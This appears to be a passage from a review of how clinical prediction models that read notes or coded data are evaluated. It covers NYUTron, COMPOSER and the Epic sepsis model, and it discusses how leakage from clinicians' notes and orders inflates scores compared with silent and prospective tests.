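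A live test of the mortality model would have been more revealing, but the team did not run one. The model's AUROC in the later-period test was 0.949, far above the 0.840 that van Aken and colleagues obtained from reconstructed admission notes. The difference in patients could explain this gap, because NYU's data covered all kinds of inpatients, many of them at little risk of dying. Text added late to the notes could also explain it, since the team paired each stay with its admission note but described no limit on when the doctor finished writing it.

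The closest thing to evidence that a deployed note-reading model repeated staff's decisions is a review of NYUTron's live predictions. Six physicians examined 100 readmissions that the model had correctly predicted, and 39 were planned. The average predicted risk was 82% for planned readmissions and 32% for unplanned ones. Discharge notes often mention the next round of chemotherapy or a scheduled operation, so the model had probably learned to recognise such plans, although the team did not test which words it used. Recognising them would have raised the live AUROC because the label counted planned readmissions.

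The physicians judged 27 of the 100 readmissions preventable. If that share holds for all the readmissions NYUTron caught, only about one in 18 of its flags was for a preventable readmission. NYUTron scored higher than the 0.71 that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues obtained for readmission from first-day billing charges. They think a model should beat that benchmark before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients. However, the hospitals differ, and planned readmissions may explain part of the difference in scores.

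### Newer live tests of models that use notes

In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025), Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues added clinical notes to COMPOSER, a sepsis model that uses coded data, and ran the combined system in two emergency departments in San Diego. If COMPOSER's risk score is above 0.75, the system raises an alarm without using the notes. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model extracts signs and symptoms from all the notes written so far, and the system ranks the possible diagnoses. It raises an alarm only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds a "suspicion of bacterial infection".

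| Test | Visits | Recall | Precision | Precision of COMPOSER alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored records, September to December 2023 | 1,746 | 72.1% | 52.9% | 22.6% |
| Live, May to June 2024 | 754 | 70.8% | 58.2% | 25.1% |

The live results were as good as the retrospective ones, so the system did not depend on text that arrived late. The live group included 139 patients with sepsis, so the percentages imply that using the notes cut false alarms from about 290 to 70 with no loss of recall.

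It is less clear how often the alarms gave staff new information. Two clinicians reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that bacterial infection was already suspected in 31 cases when the alarm went off. Shashikumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the alarms were useful even for patients who did not develop sepsis. But the alarm rule requires such a suspicion for middle-range scores, so the rule itself partly produces this finding. The finding could also mean that staff were already dealing with the infection. The team reported a precision of 81.3% in live use for patients whose clinicians had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, but gave no separate results for patients whose clinicians had not yet ordered them.

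Scores can also fall in live use for reasons other than leakage. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a three-month silent run on 884 notes in 2025. The system identifies side effects of cancer immunotherapy that the notes already describe, so there is no future outcome to leak. Its F1 score was still only 0.76, below the retrospective benchmarks. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in documentation and the mix of patients.

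Other live systems also identify conditions rather than predict outcomes. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* describes one that screens hospital patients for opioid misuse. *Artificial Intelligence for Opioid Safety Surveillance from Clinical Text*, a review of 47 studies, found that most were retrospective and few had shown an effect on patients.

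No study of a deployed model seems to have isolated the effect of leakage from notes. To measure the effect of text added after a prediction, a hospital could save every note as the live model received it, then compare the model's performance on those notes with its performance on the finished notes of the same patients. To measure how much the model relies on decisions recorded in the notes, the hospital could score only the predictions made before the first such decision. Researchers have run a test similar to the second one on a model that does not read notes.

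### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model uses coded data, and its first version included antibiotics among its inputs. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. A 2021 external validation at the University of Michigan covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.63. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

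Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and that the two sides disagreed about when sepsis begins. Setting the onset later allows more predictions made during treatment to count as early warnings.

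In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign that staff had recognised sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, without clinicians' orders.

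| Predictions included | Epic AUROC | Epic precision | Epic recall | Comparison model AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% | – |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% | 0.60 |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% | 0.51 |

About 4.9% of the stays involved sepsis, so with a precision of 5%, alerts issued before staff acted were no better than picking patients at random. The model could still achieve a high score of 0.87 in live use if the evaluation included predictions made after staff had begun treatment.

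Reliance on clinicians' orders cannot explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because the comparison model, which used no orders, also lost 0.09. Kamran and colleagues point out that both models had less data early in a stay. The scoring method may also have contributed. It used the highest prediction from each stay, and patients without sepsis could have had many more chances to receive a high score, because their stays lasted a median of 86 hours, while patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5. Epic's model lost 0.06 more than the comparison model, and that difference is a better guide than the full drop to how much the model depended on what staff had done.

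Epic's second version performed much better in the same kind of test, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran while the model was in use at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, precision ranged from 13% to 26%.

Testing a model in use creates a different problem, because an alert can prompt staff to order cultures and antibiotics, and this study's definition of sepsis required both. The alert could therefore help make the model's prediction come true. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change when the new version was introduced and the hospitals had already been using the old one. The definition also excludes patients with untreated sepsis. If the model flagged one of them, the alert would count as a false alarm, even though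 a warning would matter most for that patient.

Running a model silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, prevents the alerts from influencing the label. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently for 198,494 hospital visits. The AUROC was 0.89 under the same definition of sepsis. It did not fall when they included only predictions made before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they included only predictions made before the first lactate order.

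The lower AUROC may come mostly from comparing sicker patients with one another, rather than from strong reliance on clinicians' suspicion. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time. This would make sense if the analysis included only patients who had a lactate test, because sepsis would be more common among them and they would be harder to tell apart. The AUROC was also 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, even with no cut-off at an order.

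### When repeating a suspicion can help

A model that detects only what staff already suspect could still speed up their response. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised test of Epic's alerts at one emergency department. The system showed staff the alerts for 285 patients and hid them for another 313. Patients whose alerts were shown got antibiotics sooner. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no such improvement, so the benefit may depend on how a hospital responds to alerts.

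The CONCERN system is designed to pass on nurses' suspicions. According to *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, a trial protocol, it detects from patterns in nurses' documentation when they are watching a patient more closely. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains that nurses enter their concerns throughout the record but colleagues rarely look at these entries. An alert based on them could still be applicable, in Davis and colleagues' terms, because it could reach a doctor who does not yet know of the nurse's concern.
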